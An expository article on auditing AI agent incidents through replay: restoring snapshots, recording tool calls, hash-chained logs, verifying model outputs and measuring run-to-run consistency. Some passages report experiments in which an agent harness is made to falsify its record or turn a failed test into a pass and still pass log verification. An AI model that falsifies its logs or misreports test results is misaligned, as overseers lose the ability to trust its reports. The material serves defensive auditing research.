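A restored environment can look identical to the original and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) demonstrated this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using a benchmark where an agent fills in the hidden slots of a grid. They replaced the language model with a fixed script that contained the right answers, so any difference had to come from the environment. They built a snapshot tool for the environment and first tested it with random tool failures turned off. In each of 144 checks, they restored five copies and compared their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. Every check passed. Comparing hashes also detected all 45 changes they introduced on purpose.

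They then let tool calls fail at random, at a rate of either 5% or 20%, with the script retrying after each failure. They took snapshots a third or two-thirds of the way through the tasks, which gave them 24 different states, and compared what happened next:

| Comparison | States that differed, 5% failures | States that differed, 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Live run and a second run from the start with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
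| Live run and a state rebuilt by re-executing the recorded actions | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot, in a process with the same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and a snapshot restored with its place in the random sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots were byte-identical, but they didn't record the program's position in its random number sequence. Suppose a call fails whenever the next number is below 0.05, and the seed produces 0.62, 0.31, 0.88 and then 0.02. A live run that has used three numbers before the snapshot gets 0.02 next, so its next call fails. A restored copy starts the sequence again and gets 0.62, so the same call succeeds. All five copies get 0.62, so they agree with one another. Comparing them shows that the restoration is repeatable, but it can't reveal an omission they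 all share.

Knowing the seed hardly helped without knowing the position in the random sequence. At a 5% failure rate, two unrelated random sequences give the same result for one call 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), and for seven calls in a row about half the time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used the lengths of the actual runs to calculate that unrelated sequences would differ in 45% of states at the lower failure rate and 84% at the higher one. The restored snapshots differed in 38% and 83%.

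The seed, which developers set to make results reproducible, also hid the problem by making the copies produce the same wrong continuation. In an earlier experiment without seeds, the five copies differed in 17 and 22 of the 24 states, so comparing them would have shown that something was wrong.

The researchers first used one fixed seed, which gave worse results (18 and 24). They then added per-state seeds, which gave the 9 and 20, and chose these as the main result after seeing both sets. The 24 states are not a random sample, so the percentages don't carry over to other systems. Neither limitation affects the demonstration, because adding the missing position removed every difference.

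Snapshots of a whole machine are less likely to have this gap, since they copy the memory in which ordinary programs keep their place in the sequence. However, cloud providers don't want copies of a machine to share random numbers, because software also uses them to generate passwords and unique identifiers. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies an identifier that changes whenever a virtual machine returns to an earlier state, so that software can reseed its generators. Chalios (2022) explained in *#snapsafe* that Linux used this signal to reseed its kernel's generator, while all other generators stayed identical in every copy. A restored agent may therefore continue some random sequences and restart others, so an auditor has to find out which ones its tools use.

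### Should every replay come with a certificate?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should report a replay certificate based on a fixed test procedure and a pass mark chosen in advance. The certificate must compare restored runs with a separate reference run, either the live run or one rebuilt from the recorded actions, rather than with another copy of the same snapshot. They also ask for evidence that the comparison can detect differences.

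The kind of agreement needed between the restored state and the original depends on the auditor's claim. A claim about what would have happened in one particular run needs run-by-run agreement, which means that, given the same random numbers, the restored run does the same thing as the reference at every step. For a claim such as "the agent pays more than $100 in nine cases out of ten", agreement in distribution is enough. This means that, over many runs with different random numbers, each outcome occurs about as often from the restored state as from the original. The restored state can then start at a different place in the random sequence, as long as each continuation gets its own random numbers. If fifty continuations shared one place in the sequence, they could all meet the same tool failure, and the auditor would mistake a single chance failure for a pattern.

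Agreement in distribution takes many runs to establish. If the agent pays about 90% of the time, running fifty continuations from each state gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points on the difference between the two rates. Reducing that to five points takes about 280 from each. In the run-by-run comparison, finding no differences among the 24 states would be compatible with a true difference rate of up to 14%, even if the states had been a random sample.

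The strongest reason to require a certificate is that restoration can fail without any warning. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored database files in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the program kept using the databases it had already loaded into memory. No error message appeared, and they found the problem only by checking the restored contents. They also examined an AppWorld study by Min and colleagues that rebuilt 590 states by re-executing recorded code. That study compared hashes of the code but not of the resulting states, so it showed that both runs had executed the same code but not that they had reached the same states. Similarly, *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) concludes that agreement among reconstructions of a language model's stored intermediate calculations doesn't show that they match the state the live model reached.

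Checking a restored state is also feasible, at least in test environments. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) verified all 260 of its restored AppWorld states before letting any agent continue.

One reasonable objection is that in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own experiment, the final grade never changed, however much the runs differed along the way. But their script retried failed calls until they succeeded, whereas a language model might give up or try another tool. Nobody has measured how often that changes the result. Another objection is that a certificate is less important for comparing two policies. If both branches start from the same restored state, the comparison is valid for that state, even if the state differs slightly from the original. The certificate matters when the auditor wants to apply the finding to the actual incident.

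The requirement is hardest to meet in that case because the live run is over and the auditor can't continue it again. Hosted models make it even harder. When the researchers sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, none of the four replies they could compare matched, so they could not get run-by-run agreement for the whole agent on that service.

The auditor can usually do a more modest check by restoring the environment to a point before the policy lookup, repeating the recorded tool calls against test systems, and comparing the results with the record. If the policy page comes back with different wording, the restoration has failed and there is no point in running the model. Even if everything matches, the check covers only the tools and data that those calls used. A company can go further by testing its restoration method on ordinary runs before anything goes wrong,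 while it still has live runs to compare against.

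## What does exact replay show, and what does it miss?

Exact replay can show an auditor what happened even after the provider has withdrawn the model and someone has edited the policy page, because it needs only the record and the agent's program. It shows nothing new about the model, and any gap or false entry in the record carries over into the replay.

### Recording and matching

Developers wrap each boundary in a small piece of code. While the agent is live, this wrapper passes each request on and saves a copy of the request and its result. During replay, it looks up the saved result instead of passing the request on.

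```
record(name, request):
    k = count[name] = count[name] + 1
    result = call_real_boundary(name, request)
    log[name, k] = (request, result, metadata)
    return result

replay(name, request):
    k = count[name] = count[name] + 1
    if log has no entry [name, k]:        stop, "extra call"
    if log[name, k].request ≠ request:    stop, "different request"
    return log[name, k].result

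when the program ends:
    if any log entry is unused:           stop, "missing call"
```

Each entry needs an occurrence number because an agent calls the same boundary many times. During replay, the third call to the model gets the third recorded reply. The metadata typically include the model version and sampling settings. Chawla and Koul save these so that developers can notice when they have changed.

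For the refund, the log would look like this:

| Entry | Request | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| model[1] | The customer's complaint | Look up the order |
| read_order[1] | The order number | One item, $400 |
| model[2] | The conversation so far | Open the refund policy |
| read_policy[1] | The policy page | The old text, with its $100 limit |
| model[3] | The conversation so far | Refund $400 |
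| refund[1] | $400 to this customer | A receipt |
| model[4] | The conversation so far | A polite confirmation |

The auditor starts the version of the program that was running on the day. The program builds its first request from the complaint, the request matches model[1], and the wrapper returns the recorded instruction to look up the order. The replay continues until the program receives the $400 decision from model[3]. The auditor can pause there and step through the code that leads to the payment call. If that code sends $400 to the refund tool without comparing it with any limit, the auditor has found a missing check. The wrapper returns the recorded receipt for the payment call, so no money moves.

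The auditor can also find out whether a permission rule would have blocked an action. Suppose the auditor adds a rule that blocks refunds above $100. The program receives the same decision to refund $400, blocks the refund, and tells the model. The replay then stops at model[4], because the recorded request contained a receipt and the new one contains a refusal. The rule would have stopped this payment, but the record can't show what the agent would have done next. It might have offered $100, or split the refund into four payments.

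Exact replay never calls the model, so twenty replays will return $400 twenty times, whether the model pays in this situation almost every time or once in fifty runs. Nakajima (2026) states explicitly in *The Log is the Agent* that the determinism applies to replaying an existing log, not to the agent. In Nakajima's demonstration, two runs of an investment-research agent with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls produced byte-identical logs, but every response came from storage.

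### When does a request match?

The pseudocode requires an identical request, which is often too strict. A request may contain a session number or a list whose order has no meaning, so systems such as the one in *Repair or Resample?* put requests into a standard form before comparing them. Chronicle, Chawla and Koul's system, checks only how many times the program calls each boundary, so it doesn't detect when calls to two different boundaries swap order. Chawla and Koul say that a running fingerprint of the order would fix this with little overhead.

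Some tools ignore the sequence of requests and look up results by content alone, which fails when the same request has different answers at different times. If the refund agent reads the order before and after paying, the two requests are identical, but the first result is "paid" and the second is "refunded". Syed and Silaghi (2026), in *Pollard*, tested a cache that used only the arguments as its key, and it reused a result in the wrong place 930 times. Their own system prevented this by making each step's identifier depend on all the steps before it. To check that strict replay never touched the outside world, they substituted a function that fails if called, and nothing called it in 155 replays.

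Replaying responses in a fixed order causes problems when developers test a changed agent. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a new prompt that makes an insurance agent read the policy before the submission instead of after it. Neither read affects the other, but a replay that serves responses in the old order returns the wrong document. The paper proposes looking up each response by the arguments of the call and the simulated state of the session. This suits tests of new behaviour, but strict order is better for auditing a past run, because if the original program makes its requests in a different order, something is wrong with the replay.

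Tools also differ in how they handle a request that doesn't match the recording. Nakajima's tool has a permissive mode, which makes a fresh model call for any request that has changed, and a strict mode, which stops at the first event that differs. Permissive mode is convenient for development, but its output mixes recorded decisions with new ones, so an auditor who doesn't check for fresh calls could mistake a new decision for the one under investigation.

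### Testing a repair against the recorded incident

Cut-point replay, which runs some boundaries live and serves the rest from the record, is mainly a way to test repairs. Chawla and Koul tried it on six incidents they wrote themselves: an oversized refund, a payment in the wrong currency, a trade that had dollars and shares mixed up, an email sent to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. In each one, a fixed script standing in for the model chose an action, a tool carried it out and the script replied.

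Recording took 23 microseconds per call, about 0.008% of an assumed 300 milliseconds for a typical model call. With a real model on a laptop, calls took about three seconds each, and the added time was too small to distinguish from normal variation. Full replay gave the same result in all 20 repetitions. This confirms that the mechanism works but is weak evidence about real agents, because the scripted model would have given the same answers anyway.

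Their more informative experiment tested whether the tests could catch faulty repairs. Each repaired tool now had a guard, such as a cap on refunds. They made 192 small changes to the repaired code, for example by reversing a comparison or altering a number. Each altered version is called a mutant, and a test kills a mutant if the change alters the test's verdict. The cut-point tests replayed the model's recorded decision, ran the tool live and checked that the guard blocked the action. They killed 51 of the mutants. A comparison test that used recorded results at every boundary, including the tool call, killed none.

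The comparison test failed because the tool was a boundary. The replay returned the tool's recorded result without running its code, so changes to that code could not affect the outcome, and the test rejected all six correct repairs. Likewise, exact replay of the refund can examine a limit check in the program around the refund tool, but it skips a check inside the tool. An auditor therefore needs to know where the developers placed the boundaries before concluding that a check was absent.

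None of the 141 surviving mutants let the recorded unsafe action through. No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of them, because they didn't change what the tool did with the recorded input. For instance, changing "more than $100" to "$100 or more" makes no difference to a $400 refund. The other 31 still blocked the action but changed details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label. The tests caught 62% of the 82 mutants that did change what the tool did with the recorded input.

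Each recording tests only one input, so a pass shows that the repair would have stopped this incident, not that the guard works in general. The six incidents also lack the loops, retries and multiple agents that make real failures hard to reproduce. Chronicle can't yet record parallel tool calls or reproduce an error that a boundary raised. The tool really runs, so the tester has to point it at a test system.

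### Inputs that the recorder misses

A recorder captures only the boundaries that someone has wrapped. Suppose the refund program reads the computer's clock directly to decide whether an order is still within its 30-day return period. A replay two months later reads the current date instead of the original one and takes a different path. If this changes a later request, a strict replay will stop there. If it changes only something that the replay doesn't compare, the auditor may never find out that the replay differed from the original run.

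Syed and Silaghi measured how easily such gaps go unnoticed. They ran a small agent in several popular frameworks while a separate program counted its calls. The recorder captured all 360 events when they wrapped every boundary. It missed 120 tool events when they wrapped only the model calls, and 240 model events when they wrapped only the tools. The agent behaved the same way each time, so the omissions showed up only in the separate count.

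Recording at the network level doesn't rely on developers to mark each call. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes a proxy that sits between the agent and the internet and copies every exchange. During replay, the agent has no network access, so a request that isn't in the record can't silently go to a live service. All 250 replays, across five workloads, reproduced the recorded runs completely, and the median step took 98.3% less time. A proxy suits an agent whose code the auditor can't change, but it records only network traffic, so it won't capture the local clock, random numbers or files on the same machine.

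Durable workflow engines, which keep long-running business processes going after a crash, restrict what a program may do so that it can be replayed. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* describes one such engine. It separates workflow code, which must be deterministic, from activities, which do everything else, including model calls and database queries. The engine saves the result of every activity. After a crash, it runs the workflow code again from the start, using the saved results instead of repeating the activities, and continues live when it reaches the end of the saved history.

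The walkthrough also shows what happens when a program breaks the rule. A reporting program draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. The first run draws 84 and starts a timer. The replay draws 14, skips the timer and goes straight to the report. The history contains a timer at that point, so the replay can't continue. By default, Temporal keeps retrying, because it is designed to finish the job. An auditor would treat the mismatch as a finding, since it means the code has changed or depends on something nobody recorded. A company that already runs its agent on such an engine has much of the record that exact replay needs, without installing a separate recorder.

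### Replaying only the permission decision

An auditor who only wants to know whether a rule allowed the payment can check that decision without replaying the rest of the run. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate between an agent and its tools that decides whether to allow each action, refuse it or hold it for a human. The decision depends on the action in a standard form, the version of the policy and the state of the system. The gate must reach the same decision whenever these three inputs are the same, so the auditor can recompute it at any time.

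In Fatmi's example, an agent asks to send an e-mail and the gate holds it for approval. Recalculating the gate's decision from the same inputs gives the same result, while recalculating it under a stricter policy gives a refusal. Fatmi calls this counterfactual replay, but it only recalculates the gate's decision and does not continue the agent's run or simulate a new one.

The method would give the refund auditor a clear answer about the $400 refund under any version of the shop's rules, including rules written after the incident. The sample record contains only a fingerprint of the system's state, so somebody must also keep the state itself. The rule must also be one that a program can apply, such as "refunds above $100 need approval" rather than "refund generously when the customer has a good reason". Fatmi leaves the agent's reasoning out of scope, so the replay can't show why the agent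 asked for $400.

### Can the auditor trust the record?

The usual protection for a log is a hash chain, in which a hash function H computes each entry's fingerprint h from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone later changes the $400 in the log to $100, that entry's fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. A person who controls the whole log can still recalculate the chain, so someone else has to hold a copy of the last fingerprint. Syed and Silaghi make the same point about their own system. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) adds that detecting missing final entries requires an end marker kept somewhere else. An attacker who can edit both the log and its end marker can shorten the log and rewrite the marker.

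Signatures show who wrote an entry. Dapr (2026), another workflow engine, added optional signing in version 1.18. The engine signs every event and checks the chain each time it loads the history (Dapr, *Workflow history signing*). This protects against later edits by anyone without the signing key, but not against a program that writes a false entry.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested that weakness by giving the coding agent aider a hash chain and making it falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification. *Hearsay* also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

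Records can also be wrong without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found missing calls in 19 of 28 unmodified SWE-agent runs with one model. An exact replay built from such a record could run to the end without error and never include the rejected reply.

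*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no check of the agent's own log can rule out actions missing from it. Suppose the shop claims that the agent never refunds more than $100 without approval, and the auditor has only the harness's log. In one possible history, the log is complete and the claim is true. In another, the agent also made an unapproved $400 refund that the harness left out. Both histories produce the same log, so any method that reads only the log must give them the same verdict, and a verdict of "true" would be wrong for the second. Signing the log entries doesn't help, because the missing refund has no entry to sign.

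Disproving the claim is easier than proving it, because it takes only one authenticated $400 refund and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it. Proving the claim requires an independent record that would show any refund, such as the payment provider's. Comparing the agent's log with the provider's record is therefore more useful to the refund auditor than checking the log's signatures. The comparison should look for both payments missing from the log and log entries for payments that never happened.

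Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison. A separate program recorded the traffic between harness and model, which processes ran, and which files changed. The team fixed the comparison rules in advance and applied them to 84 unaltered records and 66 altered ones. The method found 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms. In a similar test, the best language model that read records without this second source detected about half of the alterations.

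Auditors need a record of the processes as well as the traffic. In 11 runs, the researchers made the harness change a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the log. The recorded traffic therefore contained the false pass, but the exit code of the test process showed the failure every time. These results cover coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the method works only if the harness cannot bypass the recorder.

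When an agent acts on an outside service, that service could keep the second record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. A payment provider's signed receipt for $400 would be good evidence even if the shop controlled every other record. The scheme would work only with services that adopted it.

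### Did the logged reply come from the claimed model?

Even a complete and unaltered log doesn't show that the model named in it produced the $400 decision. The provider could have served a cheaper, compressed version, or a fault could have affected how the software picked tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. A verifier usually can't demand identical output because of rounding, so most checking methods allow small numerical differences. These methods are also faster than generating the text again, because the verifier can feed the whole logged text through the model at once.

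*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each token. For every 32 tokens, the provider saves a fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the last layer, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the uncompressed data. The verifier recomputes the values and accepts differences up to a set threshold. In tests on three models, the method caught every attempted change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

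Activation fingerprints show that a model can process a text, but not that it generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it and save valid fingerprints.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore check the choice of tokens. Their main method needs the seed that the provider used. In vLLM, the serving software they used for most of their tests, the seed fixes an amount of noise gᵢ for each possible token i. The software multiplies the noise by the temperature T, adds it to the token's score ℓᵢ and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier computes the same totals and measures how far the logged token t falls short of the best one:

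δ = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + T·gₜ)

Suppose the verifier computes a score of 7.33 for "100" and 7.31 for the logged "400". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.02, but a gap of 5 would suggest that the token didn't come from this model with this seed. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect.

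This evidence is better for checking a provider's general conduct than for checking one decision. The method averages over many tokens because a single token rarely gives enough information, so it might miss a forged amount in an otherwise genuine log. It also requires the model's weights, so outside auditors of closed models can't use it.

Later work tries to remove the tolerance or the need for weights. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier can predict outputs exactly, even across four types of NVIDIA processor, if the provider also reports its set-up and the batch size at the time. The check then becomes pass or fail. For closed models, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) repeats parts of the computation inside secure hardware. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the provider commit to its model in advance and later prove that a run stayed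 within an allowed numerical distance of it.

Cryptographic proofs can provide stronger guarantees, but they have limits. In *Sable* (2026), the verifier supplies a number that fixes the seed, so the provider can't try several seeds and keep the answer it prefers. The current version would expose a closed model's weights, so it works only for open models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves that a standardized version of a model produces a given text, but warns that this doesn't show the original run took place. An auditor who obtained such a proof after the refund would know that the standardized model could produce the $400 decision, but not whether it did so that day.

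All of these methods depend on something the provider keeps or reveals, and some require preparation before the run. If no such arrangement exists, an auditor of a closed model can still ask the provider for its stored copy of the call. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched their independent record byte for byte. A matching copy would confirm the wording of the $400 decision, but not which version of the model produced it.

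## When do two runs count as the same?

A report that 45 of 50 continuations matched the original refund run means little until the auditor says what had to match. A continuation that pays the same $400 without opening the policy page matches if the auditor compares payments, but not if they compare tool calls.

### Levels of comparison

The levels below go from strict comparisons of the whole record to comparisons of how the run ended. Most come from Khatchadourian's financial-agent study.

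| Level | What has to match | A difference it would detect in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | Every character of the record | The confirmation starts with "Hello" instead of "Hi" |
| Tool names, arguments and results | Each call, its inputs and what came back | The agent refunds $100 instead of $400 |
| Ordered tool names | The sequence of tools, including repeats | The agent opens the policy before the order |
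| Set of tools | Which tools appear at all | The agent never opens the policy |
| Final state | Databases and files at the end | The customer's balance is different |
| Final decision | The agent's conclusion | The agent refuses the refund |

Two runs that match at one level of detail also match at any level that keeps only some of those details. Runs with identical bytes made the same calls, runs with the same calls used the tools in the same order, and runs with the same order used the same set of tools. The reverse doesn't hold, since two runs can call the refund tool at the same point but send different amounts.

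The final state doesn't fit neatly into this order. Identical calls leave identical states only if both runs start from the same state and nothing else affects the tools, such as a random number or another user. Different calls can also leave the same state. τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, grades agents on the final state because there are many acceptable ways to do the job. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) also grades this way and notes that this doesn't measure how the agent got there.

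An agent can read the same order and policy in two runs and reach opposite decisions, because the model decides after the tools have returned. It can also reach the same decision through different tool paths. An auditor who wants to know whether two runs match in both respects therefore has to compare their decisions as well as their tool paths.

### The same decision by different routes

Khatchadourian compared 2,957 recorded runs on two kinds of invented financial work, with 50 cases of each. In the compliance task, the agent looked into a suspicious transaction and chose to dismiss, investigate or escalate it. In the data task, it looked into a faulty record and chose to fix, escalate or quarantine it. These are four of the twelve combinations of model and task, with the share of cases in which every run agreed:

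| Model and task | Runs per case | Decision | Set of tools | Order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the data task, Sonnet 4 repeated itself on either 84% or 26% of cases, depending on what counts as the same. On the compliance task, it always used the same tools for a given case, so its paths varied only in the order or number of calls. On three compliance cases, GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, called the same tools in the same order in all eight runs but didn't always reach the same decision.

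The path can matter even when the decision doesn't change. In one data case, Sonnet 4 was given a record with a negative trade price and chose quarantine in all three runs, but it called the tool that alerts a human only in the first. The log doesn't show whether the alert went through.

The 84% figure probably overstates the agent's consistency. When the test program couldn't find a decision in the model's reply, it filled in "quarantine" without recording that it had done so. Khatchadourian's follow-up study, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), found that quarantine was also Sonnet 4's most common decision on 49 of the 50 data cases.

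The follow-up also tested newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with three runs per case and a log that included arguments and results. It used a more lenient measure, the share of runs that followed the most common decision or path. Agreement on decisions was 95% for Terra and 94% for Sonnet 5, compared with 69% and 67% on tool order, and 52% and 45% on full calls. With three runs, this measure can't fall below 33%, because one run still counts as the most common when all three differ. Sonnet 5's 45% therefore means it repeated the same full calls in all three runs on at most 18% of cases.

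Some of those differences were trivial and others mattered, occasionally within the same case. In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always escalated. In the first run, it searched past fixes with a term that found nothing. In the other two, a slightly different term found an entry covering 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. An auditor would want to know that the first run lacked this evidence. But all three runs also counted as different because the agent worded its reason for escalating differently each time.

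Khatchadourian sorted the differences in the older records by type. In 627 groups of repeated runs, every run reached the same decision, but the tool path varied in 122 of those groups. Only the order of the tools changed in 17 groups, the agent used the same tools a different number of times in 58, and it used different tools in 47. Most of the 47 involved a tool that takes an action or applies a control, rather than one that only looks something up.

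### How many runs does agreement take?

The measure in the table above is called case unanimity. A case scores 1 if all k of its runs agree and 0 otherwise, and the reported figure is the average over cases. It doesn't give the share of individual runs that match, and it depends heavily on k. If each run independently gives one decision with probability p and a second decision otherwise, then

P(all k runs agree) = pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ

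Khatchadourian calculates that if an agent chooses the more common of two decisions with probability p = 0.9, three runs all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs all agree only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸). Agreement falls even though the agent is the same, because more runs give the rarer decision more chances to appear.

This makes some comparisons between models unfair. On the data task, Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS were both unanimous on 84% of cases, but Sonnet 4 had three runs per case and GPT-OSS had eight. If every case were alike, p would be about 94% for Sonnet 4 and 98% for GPT-OSS.

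An auditor with a single incident has a similar problem, because three matching replays are weak evidence that the agent would always do the same. An agent that overpays 37% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of overpaying in three replays in a row. The chance is about the same for eight overpayments in a row if the agent overpays 69% of the time, and for fifty in a row if it overpays 94% of the time.

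Runs can also agree perfectly on a wrong answer. In a bookkeeping test in *DFAH-Bench*, a small model answered "investigate" in all three runs of a case, even though the discrepancy was twice the size that required escalation. Perfect agreement doesn't show that the records are complete either. When Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from every record in that test, and then all the calls, the records still agreed perfectly.

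### How repeatable are agents?

Other studies find that agents often vary between runs. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. Each set of ten runs contained 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences on average, depending on the model. On questions where a model used at most two sequences, 82% to 87% of its answers were correct, compared with 41% to 65% where it used four or more. Part of this gap arises because hard questions cause both variation and errors. Variation is still a useful warning sign, but consistent answers can also be wrong, as they were on 5.5% to 10% of questions.

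Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times per task, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They were more consistent in which kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of aircraft emergency procedures, reports that 30.6% of its 876 pairings of model and task had both successes and failures in just three runs. Two of the models each succeeded in about 59% of runs, but one succeeded in all three runs on 51% of tasks and the other on 43%.

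### 71 failed runs in AppWorld

The level of comparison also determines which restored runs an investigator accepts as faithful copies. Liu and Lu tested this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, using all 71 failures from an archive of 147 AppWorld runs by a GPT-4o agent. The agent had acted by writing code, so they reran its recorded code unchanged in a fresh copy of AppWorld, without using a model.

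They controlled randomness in two ways. One method set the random seed once, at the start. The other also reset it to the same value before every recorded step. They ran each replay twice and accepted it only if both attempts matched the archive:

| What had to match | Accepted with the seed set once | Accepted with the seed reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
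| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Resetting the seed before each step let 26 more runs pass the full check, but only four more when printed output was ignored. The difference came mainly from login tokens, whose random expiry times changed the printed text and stopped 25 replays early. When Liu and Lu let the rest of the code run, 24 of the 25 ended with the right database changes and the right verdict. The other never finished within the time limits, so no entry in the table reaches 71.

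The remaining four replays printed the right text and received the right verdict, but left different data in the simulated phone app. Liu and Lu inspected the tables to make sure the difference wasn't just in how the files were written.

Comparing text rejected 24 runs that had ended in the same checked state, and comparing verdicts accepted four that hadn't. The verdict was an especially weak test because every run in the study had failed, and runs can fail a task in many ways.

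An auditor still can't ignore the tokens. Recorded code continues regardless of what it reads, but a live agent might respond to a changed message. It is also unclear whether the original program reset its seed at every step, so the method that better matched the archive may not reflect how the agent ran.

The timing of the comparison also mattered because AppWorld's grader switched parts of the software to other databases. Exporting the final state after grading instead of before would have reduced the accepted runs from 42 to 35 with one method and from 68 to 58 with the other. Exporting from the original databases fixed all ten affected runs in the group with repeated resets.

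### Copies that passed every check and then behaved differently

One run passed all three checks under both methods, and its database tables also matched. Liu and Lu used its two restored copies to see whether anything could still differ afterwards.

Liu and Lu first had each copy request a password reset for the same e-mail address. Both requests succeeded and printed the same response, but the copies stored different reset codes. As with Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshots, this happened because the copies were at different points in their random number sequences. When they gave both copies the same seed just before the request, the difference disappeared. Either code would have worked, so the difference in stored data did not affect what the user could do.

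The difference in login tokens was more serious. The run had logged in 20 times. In the copy with repeated resets, every login produced the same token, while the other copy had 20 different ones. The program printed only the first token, which was the same in both copies, so the difference didn't appear in the output.

Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one to read data and create a playlist. In the copy with 20 tokens, the first token still worked and the program created the playlist. In the copy with one repeated token, logging out had cancelled that token, so AppWorld rejected both requests. When they made the latest token the same as the first, AppWorld rejected the requests in both copies. When they made it different, AppWorld accepted the requests in both copies, although only one of the two attempts at this last test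 finished.

Because this is a single run and the researchers chose follow-up programs that would expose the difference, it shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is common. In a smaller check of 12 runs on BFCL, a benchmark for function calling, everything they compared matched. Comparing the full arguments of every request might also have caught the token problem, because the two copies had already been sending different tokens.

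Bisimulation, an idea used in reinforcement learning, rules out such hidden differences by definition: two states are equivalent only if they give the same immediate reward and lead to states that are themselves equivalent. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, adapt the idea to agents. They take two independent runs from the same state s and score the difference d between the actions at each step. The score is 0 if the actions mean the same, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The expected total is

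U(s) = E[d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …]

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. A total of zero means that the agent does equivalent things every time it continues from that state. This is a good measure of how settled an agent's behaviour is, but it wouldn't separate the two AppWorld copies. It treats the visible conversation as the state, and both copies had the same one.

### Strict or semantic comparison?

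The main argument for semantic comparison is that runs can differ harmlessly. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how common such differences are. The study covers 1,140 traces from six models and 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, with ten runs of each model on each task. Final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the agent had called the same tools.

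Yagubyan scored the similarity of two tool sequences as

1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

so "order, policy, refund" and "order, refund" would score 0.67. The average was 0.87. Arguments were less consistent, at 0.69, where the score is the number of argument values two calls share divided by the number of distinct values in either. When tool sequences were very similar, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were less similar. Similarity of arguments had no significant relation to correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that this variation is benign.

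That conclusion is too broad for an audit. Searching for "alice" instead of "Alice" makes no difference, but refunding $400 instead of $100 does, and both are variations in an argument. The grading checked key arguments against expected patterns, so variation in the others had little chance of affecting the score. The tools were also simulated and always returned the same result for the same request.

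Software that compares agent runs often doesn't require an exact match. pkg.go.dev's *replay* (2026) describes a package that compares tool names and arguments but ignores the agent's prose. It stops at the first difference because later differences may result from it. *AgentLens* (2026) assigns confidence scores to matches between coding agents' steps: 1.0 for identical content, 0.90 for work on the same function, and 0.70 to 0.85 for similar commands of the same kind, such as two different search programs.

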